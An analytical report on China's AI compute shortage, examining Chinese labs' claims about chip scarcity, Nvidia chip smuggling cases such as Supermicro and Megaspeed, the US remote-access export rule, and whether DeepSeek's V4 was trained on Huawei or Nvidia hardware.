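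Tencent also had enough chips to rent some to other companies. Its chief executive, Pony Ma, said cloud revenue grew faster in the third quarter partly because Tencent had allocated more compute to chip rentals, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. If the rented chips were Chinese, Tencent may have had little use for them in training.

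### Alibaba's forecast

Wu spoke to investors a day after Lau. According to HK01, he said compute in China might be tightest in 2027 and 2028, and that Alibaba might cut its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. He expected the new rule to affect Alibaba's services in the coming year, and forecast that cloud revenue would grow by 30% to 45% in the next financial year. Alibaba's AI cloud revenue had just grown by 53%.

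Wu had reasons to stress the scarcity of chips. Alibaba's shares had fallen by about 40% during the year, partly because investors worried about its spending, and its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the latest quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. A shortage of chips sounds like a better reason to cut spending than a shortage of cash. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, had also filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing that month. Wu told investors that Alibaba and its customers would come to rely on Chinese chips for nearly all training, which was good publicity for T-Head.

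His growth forecast is harder to dismiss as salesmanship. He predicted slower growth in the business investors most wanted to see expand, and analysts can check the figure against Alibaba's accounts. The possible spending cut was also awkward, because Alibaba had launched a $10 billion share sale in August to pay for data centres and other computing infrastructure.

### Rationed services

On 15 November 2026, DeepSeek's users began reporting new limits on its app and website. According to World Journal, a message said that long conversations inactive for more than seven days were no longer supported because of "insufficient compute". DeepSeek also cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters and limited daily use. It made no separate announcement. The limits appeared a day before BIS issued its rule, so the rule can't have caused them.

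Memory was probably the bottleneck. A model keeps intermediate data from a conversation in the chip's memory so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each reply. World Journal reports that people in the industry thought DeepSeek was deleting this data for idle chats to make room for active users. A figure in H100 equivalents (H100e) is a poor guide to this kind of shortage.

Demand had certainly jumped. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of 19 October, up 801% from the week before. That implies it processed only about 3.7 trillion the previous week, less than in late July, so demand was erratic as well as high. DeepSeek also charges developers half as much outside peak hours, which it would have little reason to do if it had plenty of idle chips during them.

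The limits are credible evidence of a shortage, because they annoyed DeepSeek's users and risked driving them to competitors. But many of those users paid nothing. DeepSeek's paid service for developers ran V4.1 Flash with 99.46% availability from August to October, or about 12 hours of interruptions. DeepSeek seems to have had enough compute to serve paying customers fairly reliably, and may have preferred to use the rest for research rather than free chats.

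Shortages of this kind are hard to avoid when a service is free, because users have little reason to limit their use. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 419 million monthly users but earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, according to HK01. In a survey of Chinese AI users by Tencent's research institute, only 9.8% had ever paid for an AI tool. When DeepSeek introduced its limits, many users posted on its social media accounts asking Liang to start charging them.

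Chinese companies have also rationed access before. In June 2024 the video platform Kuaishou limited access to a test version of its video generator, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance made corporate customers with heavy workloads wait, Lim reports. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers in February 2025 because of "server resource constraints", according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Restricts Access as AI Model Balloons in Popularity*. Chinese companies have therefore had too few chips to serve their customers for more than two years, but they kept releasing competitive models throughout that time.

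### Late models and their other causes

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but didn't. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a source partly blamed the delay on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The source also said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain why a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters wasn't nearly ready by then.

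Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. A source who knows its operations says Moonshot expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Reporters can easily leave out that "if". Moonshot may keep some access, because the November rule does not cover some rentals and Washington can still grant licences.

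A rough calculation suggests that the forecast is plausible. Cunningham estimates that the final training run for Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest flagship, would take five days on 50,000 GB300s, or about 625,000 days on a single H100. A lab with 20,000 H100e would need about a month for that run. If the final run uses a fifth of the compute that goes into developing a model, the whole process would take about five months, close to Moonshot's usual interval between models. A lab with half as many chips would need ten months. A cluster just below the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s would need more than two years for the final run alone.

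Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally appear around January 2027. The source expects it around the middle of 2027. Moonshot's existing suppliers have until mid-February to get licences, so unless they cut it off early, a missed January release would have more to do with capacity it failed to add than with chips it lost. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

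Moonshot also has trouble copying American models. A source close to the company told Reuters that defences at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed its development, and that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The disclosure is embarrassing because Moonshot had denied in July that distillation explained K3's performance. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

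A lab that is blocked from copying a stronger model by training on its answers has to create more training data and run more experiments itself, and both take compute. The lab may then be right that it lacks chips, even if its stock hasn't shrunk.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies invest a tenth as much as American ones because they can't find chips to buy or because they can't afford more. Tencent had plenty of cash in 2025, so money wasn't its constraint, but it probably is for smaller labs. Hindustan Times notes that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to attract funds. According to HK01, Epoch AI estimates that six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. A founder who needs investors therefore has a reason to blame a late model on the US government rather than on weak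 sales.

There is less evidence that poor management caused delays. Yao said that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems and that China puts a lot of weight on leaderboard scores. Tencent was upgrading Hunyuan's team and architecture in November 2025, when it said it had enough chips, so it evidently saw possible improvements that more hardware wouldn't provide.

### Chips in stock and chips in Hong Kong

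Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, but gives no numbers. Lau's assurances support this for Tencent, at least up to 2025. A large stockpile would soften the effect of the new rule, but the chips Tencent bought for 2023 models may be too few for 2027 models.

The stockpiles do little to help smaller labs. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, an investment bank, told The Straits Times that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent capacity from their rivals. They can't easily buy Chinese chips instead. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Moonshot's complaint is therefore more credible than one from Tencent would be, even though it comes from anonymous sources.

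Companies have also learned to work with fewer chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a visit to China's main AI conference, calls compute scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Labs still want more advanced chips, and their engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese ones.

Beijing caused part of the shortage. It has kept roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would match the arithmetic speed of 240,000 GB300s, nearly five times the number Liang said he needed to train a model of the largest size. People at Chinese technology companies said in a January Mint article that the H200 had become insufficient for training the most advanced models. It is slower than newer chips, so a lab would need more of them, along with more electricity and networking. But 600,000 of them would still be useful to labs that are renting scarce capacity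 abroad.

In January, Chinese officials told some companies to buy H200s only for "necessary" purposes, such as advanced AI research. That exception seems to cover much of what the labs say they lack chips for, yet the shipment was still waiting in November. A Chinese executive would take a considerable risk by blaming a shortage on Beijing rather than Washington.

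## Who gains from hiding smuggled chips, and from whom are they hidden?

Selling Nvidia's restricted chips is not a crime inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of the smuggling trade. Chinese labs that own these chips keep quiet about them mainly because the US government could cut off their other supplies. They may also want to hide the chips from the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy domestic ones. Brokers, server makers, Nvidia and officials in several countries have their own motives for saying little.

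### What a lab could lose

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that US export rules still apply to a covered chip after a company abroad builds it into a server. A sale that is lawful in Shenzhen can therefore still break American law. But American prosecutors can seldom reach a buyer in China, and in the two largest recent cases they charged suppliers and middlemen.

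A lab has more to fear from trade sanctions, which require much less proof. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put seven companies on its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out Nvidia chips. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say any diversion had occurred. Officials will by default refuse any application to supply these companies.

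One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The listing doesn't cover Alibaba itself, but Alibaba, which has a large international cloud business, has had to answer publicly for its subsidiary's links to Megaspeed.

Suppliers and lenders can also stop doing business with a company before any government lists it. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the Commerce Department acted. Hindustan Times reports that bankers began reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, after the new rule on remote access came out in November 2026. Nobody had accused Aolani of anything, so a lab known to own smuggled chips would probably find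 it even harder to get overseas cloud contracts.

A lab also has reason to hide smuggled chips from Nvidia, which says it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Associated Press, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Large clusters regularly need parts and repairs, so a lab that lost Nvidia's support would have to find other technicians or accept more broken machines.

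The risk to a foreign share listing is harder to judge. A lab that depended on smuggled chips would have to disclose this in its prospectus or withhold information investors would want. Disclosure might not prevent the listing, since Zhipu listed in Hong Kong a year after the US added it to the Entity List. But investors would have reason to pay less for a company that might be unable to repair or replace its main cluster.

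### Hiding the same chips from Beijing

In November 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would consider projects further along case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, not a published order. Its report is consistent with Beijing's later refusal to let most H200s in from Hong Kong.

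This restriction covers foreign chips that reached China legally as well as smuggled ones, so a state-funded computing centre might keep quiet even about H20s it bought with US permission. A Chinese organisation's silence about its Nvidia chips is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that it smuggled them.

Private labs seem to have more freedom. Hindustan Times reports that China's top labs have kept using Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. Some of that hardware was in rented data centres abroad, but industry insiders said China had also built several large clusters at home with smuggled hardware, including Blackwells.

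Clusters of that size would be difficult to hide from the Chinese state. They need buildings and a lot of electricity, and local officials usually have a say in both. Some state bodies may even buy restricted chips, since local governments have named such chips in tenders. And if the leaked transcript is accurate, Liang Wenfeng told investors during a funding round that DeepSeek could buy "noncompliant" cards, and that round included a state fund.

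Labs probably worry more about public embarrassment over smuggled chips than about officials learning of them. An official who wants a lab to succeed may prefer not to ask where its chips came from, but would find it harder to ignore a press release about a new Nvidia cluster. A lab that takes public money or political credit for using Huawei's chips has the most reason to avoid publicity about its Nvidia chips. There is no publicly documented case of a lab deceiving Beijing about its Nvidia chips, so this motive for hiding them is much less well established than the fear of US sanctions.

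### What the main cases establish

The best-known allegations differ widely in how much anyone has proved.

| Case | Main allegation | Outcome by early December 2026 | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Three men used a company in South-East Asia to divert servers to China, out of $2.5 billion in orders | One guilty plea, one defendant contesting the case, one fugitive | Indictment, inspections |
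| Megaspeed | The company sent large numbers of Nvidia chips to China | Entity listing, no announced charges | Trade records, Nvidia's site checks, news investigations |
| Earthmade Computer | Its owner smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China | Arrest and indictment | Bank records, emails, shipping papers |
| DeepSeek | The lab trained models on smuggled Blackwell chips | No charges, no public proof | Anonymous sources |

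In an indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026, US prosecutors accused Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, of conspiring with a sales manager and a contractor to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. The defendants allegedly used false documents and staged dummy servers for inspectors, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

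The South-East Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors put a definite value of only $510 million on the servers that went to China. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) treats the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. The true value may lie between these two figures, because prosecutors also allege that most of the company's orders went to China and that it had no capacity to use so many servers itself. Epoch AI therefore assumes that smugglers diverted between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers.

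Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100 equivalents. At the same price per unit of compute, $510 million would buy about 29,000, still more than the 20,000 that Liang reportedly gave as DeepSeek's entire stock.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or whether Liaw is guilty. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that Liaw has not pleaded guilty and the sales manager has not appeared in court.

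Officials knew about the problem well before the public did. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the South-East Asian company and the indictment. During that time, outside analysts couldn't include one of the largest known diversions in their estimates.

Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and began buying Nvidia hardware. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued equipment containing the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because it thinks most were the more powerful Blackwells.

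The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling. Chips in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit would produce the same shortfall, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules. In the Hindustan Times article, unnamed people familiar with the company said it had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of top Nvidia chips to go to China, but the article cites no documents.

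Journalists found much of the evidence in commercial records. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia* describes how New York Times reporters traced Megaspeed's purchases through a trade database, then visited four countries and interviewed more than 30 people. Most of the chips had come from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. It checked the company's premises with Singapore's police in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments described the case in November but announced no charges.

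Some of Megaspeed's chips probably stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers remotely, which US rules mostly allowed at the time. The company therefore had a legal way to sell to China as well as a possible illegal one, and a customer who refused to discuss its contract might have been using either.

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small California company, on 1 October 2026. The FBI alleges that he sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware to the Chinese government (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The law presumes Lui innocent.

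Prosecutors allege that Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million and told the American manufacturer that they were for users outside China. A packing list showed the servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

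If that email is genuine, the people involved hid the destination from an American supplier but told an official in the country the servers passed through. At the price in that order, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips if each server held the usual eight. This estimate is rough because some of the servers contained older A100s.

If the FBI is right about the buyer, part of the Chinese state was buying smuggled chips in 2023 and 2024. The purchase would not have broken the reported ban on foreign chips in state-funded projects, because the ban came later.

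In *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*, Alleyne (2025) relayed an unverified report that DeepSeek was training its next models on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The chips had supposedly gone to data centres in other countries before smugglers took the equipment apart and moved it to China. Nvidia called the allegations unsubstantiated and "far-fetched" but said it would investigate any credible tip.

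Two prosecutions have since made that reply less credible as a general judgement. Three months after it, US prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had fooled inspectors with dummy servers. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, with smuggling 74 Blackwell servers into China. But neither case establishes that DeepSeek received any of the hardware, so the original claim still depends on anonymous sources. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, as saying he found traces of Blackwells in DeepSeek's published models, but a chip that DeepSeek rented abroad would leave the same traces as a smuggled one.

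### Brokers and server makers

End users mostly want to conceal their identity. Brokers want to conceal the destination from suppliers, because an American manufacturer that knows a server is going to China needs a licence to sell it. But brokers can be fairly open with Chinese customers, who have no reason to report them.

Brokers also have to find those customers. In July 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters identified more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them, according to Epoch AI. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. In 2025, the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip on this market.

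These advertisements show a lot about supply but very little about who ends up with the chips. They may also overstate supply, because a store can advertise chips it doesn't have and look for them only after a customer orders, and several stores may be offering the same shipment. Epoch AI guesses that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers of this kind. The rest go through arrangements buyers make themselves, which reporters are much less likely to find.

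A server maker's interests can differ from those of its staff. If the indictment is accurate, Liaw and his colleagues hid the servers' final destination from Supermicro's compliance auditors because honest answers would have ended the sales. The company benefited from the revenue, at least until the case became public. Supermicro says the alleged conduct broke its policies, and an independent review concluded in August 2026 that its current senior managers hadn't known about the scheme. That finding helps Supermicro with regulators and customers, so it deserves some caution, although the company is not a defendant.

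### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia gets paid for a chip wherever it ends up, and acknowledging widespread smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls, which the company has lobbied against. It therefore has a reason to play the problem down, though it risks losing the US government's trust if it turns out to be wrong.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He argued that servers weighing nearly two tonnes were too big to move secretly, and that buyers wouldn't risk losing access to Nvidia's parts and repairs. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that Singapore's police had already arrested three men in February 2025 over suspicious shipments of Nvidia hardware. Companies also send heavy freight across borders every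 day, so the servers' weight alone wouldn't prevent smuggling.

Huang's claim that there was "no evidence" also depended on how hard Nvidia looked. Only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance, according to the same investigation. Epoch AI notes that a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order through a broker did lead to a visit from Nvidia's staff, but they came to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

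Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed are harder to defend. When the New York Times asked about the company in late 2025, Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of chips going to China, but did not mention that it had put Megaspeed on its block list that June. Nvidia disclosed the block only in November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Both statements could be true, because a company can block a customer on suspicion alone. But by giving only the reassuring one, Nvidia left outsiders with the wrong impression of how safe it considered Megaspeed.

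Shipping records also show that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, after Nvidia's block. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg separately counted $787 million of imports. The two figures probably cover many of the same shipments, so adding them would count those shipments twice. Gupta writes in *Nvidia shipped over $800 million in AI hardware to blacklisted partner* that Nvidia itself shipped the goods, but the records may reflect sales by server makers that the block didn't stop. Nvidia has not explained the records.

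Huang resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), Megaspeed's former head, and the board reinstated him later that month. Gupta notes that the news reports don't allege that he knew of or took part in anything unlawful. Daniel Newman, a technology analyst, partly defended Nvidia, telling the New York Times that the company was growing very fast in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should have said exactly what they wanted.

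### Officials with something to explain

The US government may have deliberately delayed acting in the Megaspeed smuggling case. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have put off restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said publicly that the Commerce Department acted too late.

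According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. In a joint statement that they said was meant to correct inaccurate information, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) mentioned no pause and described one investigation that passed from Commerce to Justice. Both departments had their own conduct to defend, so their timeline is good evidence of the steps they took but weaker evidence that they acted promptly.

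But US officials can also gain from publicity. In the same statement, they said they had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations and that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold. Prosecutors can win credit by making a scheme sound as large as possible, which is another reason to separate the $510 million in the Supermicro case from the $2.5 billion.

Smuggling supports Chinese officials' argument that export controls don't work, but it also shows that Chinese labs still want American chips, which undermines the case for buying Huawei's.

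A reputation for smuggling now makes it harder for Singapore and Malaysia to get advanced chips. The November rule requires licences for shipments to both countries, as well as to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies are exempt if they report what they send. Singapore and Malaysia would have preferred to look like safe destinations, but both have acknowledged investigating whether chips moved on to other countries.

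### Silence after the remote-access rule

When overseas rentals were mostly legal, a Chinese lab might still have hidden one from competitors, or from officials who could close the loophole. The November 2026 rule gives labs a stronger reason to hide rentals, because some previously legal ones could become violations if they continue past the February 2027 licensing deadline. The rule applies even when a lab rents through an intermediary.

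Insiders told the Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times carries, that Chinese companies were trying to keep renting computing power by exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China. The insiders called these arrangements risky and doubted that they would provide clusters large enough to train new models.

The rule also makes smuggled chips more valuable, because labs have fewer legal alternatives. A lab that used to train in Malaysia may now depend on a cluster in China, and would have more to lose if publicity helped US officials find its suppliers. Higher prices would give brokers a similar reason to protect their customers.

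But the threat of sanctions may be weaker for a lab that has already lost its overseas rentals. In the earlier example, a lab would lose 100 units of value if sanctioned, and disclosure made sanctions 25 percentage points more likely, so silence was worth 25 units. If 40 units came from cloud contracts that the new rule has ended, sanctions can take only the other 60, and silence is worth 15. A lab that still hopes for a licence keeps the full incentive to stay quiet, because BIS will judge applications case by case and would probably not favour an admitted buyer of smuggled chips.

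Hiding smuggled chips should also become harder. Suppliers must now get records of overseas data centres' checks on who owns their customers, and must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nvidia plans to require buyers outside the United States to use software that locates their servers. Most of this information will go to governments and suppliers, so officials may soon know much more about China's compute than independent analysts do.

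## Were models credited to Chinese chips really trained on them?

Several Chinese companies say they trained large models on Chinese chips, with varying evidence. A lab that can't discuss its use of Nvidia chips can still discuss its use of Huawei's. Meituan probably did train its LongCat 2.0 model on about 50,000 Chinese chips, as it says. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei's chips, but there is no public evidence that DeepSeek used them for the most demanding part of its training. A US official has alleged that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips, but no one has proved it.

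### What "trained on Huawei" can cover

A lab pre-trains a model on a huge amount of text, then refines it in post-training with selected examples and reinforcement learning. "Trained on Huawei" could refer to either stage, or to a small part of one, and careless readers also apply it to models that use Huawei's chips only for inference.

These stages need very different amounts of compute. For DeepSeek's V3, pre-training took 96% of the chip-hours and post-training only 0.2%. A lab could therefore give Huawei's chips a tiny share of the work and truthfully say it had used them in training. Post-training has grown since then. R1 needed about 5% as many chip-hours as V3. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and merged their abilities into one, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

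Post-training also suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does. Cunningham says that most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating possible answers, which is much like inference. In pre-training, all the chips in a cluster must constantly exchange updates, and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others.

A vague claim about training can help everyone involved without anyone having to lie. The lab gets political credit for using Chinese chips and doesn't have to give up its Nvidia chips or describe them to Washington. Huawei gets to advertise its chips for training, the work where buyers doubt them most. Beijing gets an argument that export controls have failed. Investors responded to V4 on the day of its release, when shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, rose 10%.

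### The allegation about V4

On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American hardware. A second Reuters story reported that the official also predicted DeepSeek would claim to have trained the model on Huawei's chips.

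The official wouldn't say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters called the statement government confirmation of The Information's earlier report that DeepSeek had smuggled chips into China. An official may have seen intelligence that reporters can't get, so the statement makes the report somewhat more credible. But it came from one unnamed person, who may have relied on some of the same sources as The Information.

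The allegation was also politically useful. Washington was debating whether to let Chinese companies buy the H200, and two former White House officials immediately cited the Blackwell story as a reason not to. One of them, Saif Khan, argued that the smuggling showed how short China was of its own chips and that H200s would therefore be "a lifeline". The official who made the allegation declined to say how it would affect the decision on H200 sales to DeepSeek.

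The official expected DeepSeek to release the model as soon as the following week, but the V4 preview came out on 24 April, two months later. DeepSeek could have done more training in that time, on any of its chips.

### What the companies said in April

Huawei said its chips were used for some of V4's training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, but Cunningham points out that Huawei didn't say which stage. Huawei also announced "full support" for DeepSeek's models, which TrendForce describes as software for running V4 on several generations of Ascend chips, plus reference code for fine-tuning it. These tools are for people using the finished model, so they are not evidence of how DeepSeek trained it.

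Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, writes that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train V4. V4's technical report contains no such statement in its sections on infrastructure, pre-training and post-training. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips, but has not said whether US rules barred their export to China.

Only one passage in those sections mentions Huawei. It describes scheduling the model's experts in small groups, so that chips can compute on one group while data for the next is moving. DeepSeek "validated" this method on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. It measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference and up to 1.96 times for tasks such as writing answers during reinforcement learning. Its published code for the method uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

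Successfully testing one method on Ascend chips is much less than training a model on them. But *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), an article on the government website of DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, singles out this passage and presents V4 as a "symbolic break from Nvidia reliance".

### Signs of Nvidia in the technical report

The training sections of *DeepSeek-V4* suggest that the model was trained on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek built the training software on the system it had developed for V3, which it trained on Nvidia H800s. The report also describes dividing the backward pass, in which a model learns from its errors, among "SMs", the processing units of an Nvidia chip. The backward pass happens only in training, so DeepSeek evidently wrote training code for Nvidia chips, though it could have had another version for Ascend.

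Timing is another reason to doubt that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit format that Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't directly support, according to Cunningham. The newer Ascend 950 does, but according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), only the 950DT version is meant for training. Cunningham expected that version in late 2026, months after V4 came out. DeepSeek could have used 910Cs with a different number format, but would have had to rework much of its software.

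The report doesn't identify which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. Its sections on training give no chip count, chip-hours or cost, all of which DeepSeek had published for V3. They do give the size of the job. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, uses 49 billion parameters at a time and learned from 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training it took about

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

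three times as many as V3. If DeepSeek had used the same 2,048 H800s at the same speed, it would have needed a little over five months. With 6,000 of them it would have needed less than two. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V4 without any Blackwells.

The official's allegation is also feasible. Liang's leaked figures imply that until about the end of March 2026, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s, or at most 4,000 Blackwells. That many Blackwells could have pre-trained V4-Pro in about a month.

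### What nobody has proved about V4

The official is hard to judge by these predictions. The published model has no signs of American hardware, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek removed them or there were none to remove. The prediction that DeepSeek would credit Huawei partly came true, although the clearest claim came from Huawei. That prediction was easy to make because, according to Reuters, DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese suppliers several weeks of early access to V4 and had given Nvidia and AMD none.

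Hindustan Times reports that Huawei has installed many of its latest chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Even proof of a large cluster there wouldn't show that the models credited to Chinese chips were trained on them.

The official and Huawei could both be right if DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Blackwells and used Ascend chips for some of the post-training. Outsiders still don't know whether DeepSeek had Blackwells in China, how many, what it did with them, or what share of the training ran on Huawei's chips. The US government could answer some of these questions by publishing its evidence, but it has not.

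Later reports about V4 and Huawei mostly concern work done outside DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a research group including Huawei said it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The article traces the claim to Shenzhen's city government. The paper *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also covers post-training V4 models on Huawei's hardware. Both projects started from models DeepSeek had already released.

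Feng (2026) notes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but struggle with training. Post-training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips would hardly be the "leap" in the title if DeepSeek had already done the much harder job of pre-training the model on them.

### Is DeepSeek training V5 on Ascend?

On 3 November 2026, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the Ascend 950 as the planned core hardware and says this could extend DeepSeek's partnership with Huawei from inference to full training in 2027.

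About two weeks later, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascend chips. Both accounts could be right if DeepSeek had begun trial runs and planned the main run for 2027. The Journal's sources said that if DeepSeek succeeded in training V5 mainly on Huawei's hardware, it would show that Chinese chips could handle such training.

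DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this. But *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* suggests that V5 would be its first large model to begin training on Ascend. If so, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on other chips.

The plan is at least feasible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days. At the same speed per chip, the 16,000 Ascend 950s Liang mentioned could pre-train another model of V4-Pro's size in about two months. A much larger model would take far longer. Liang also didn't say whether the chips allocated to him were the version meant for training.

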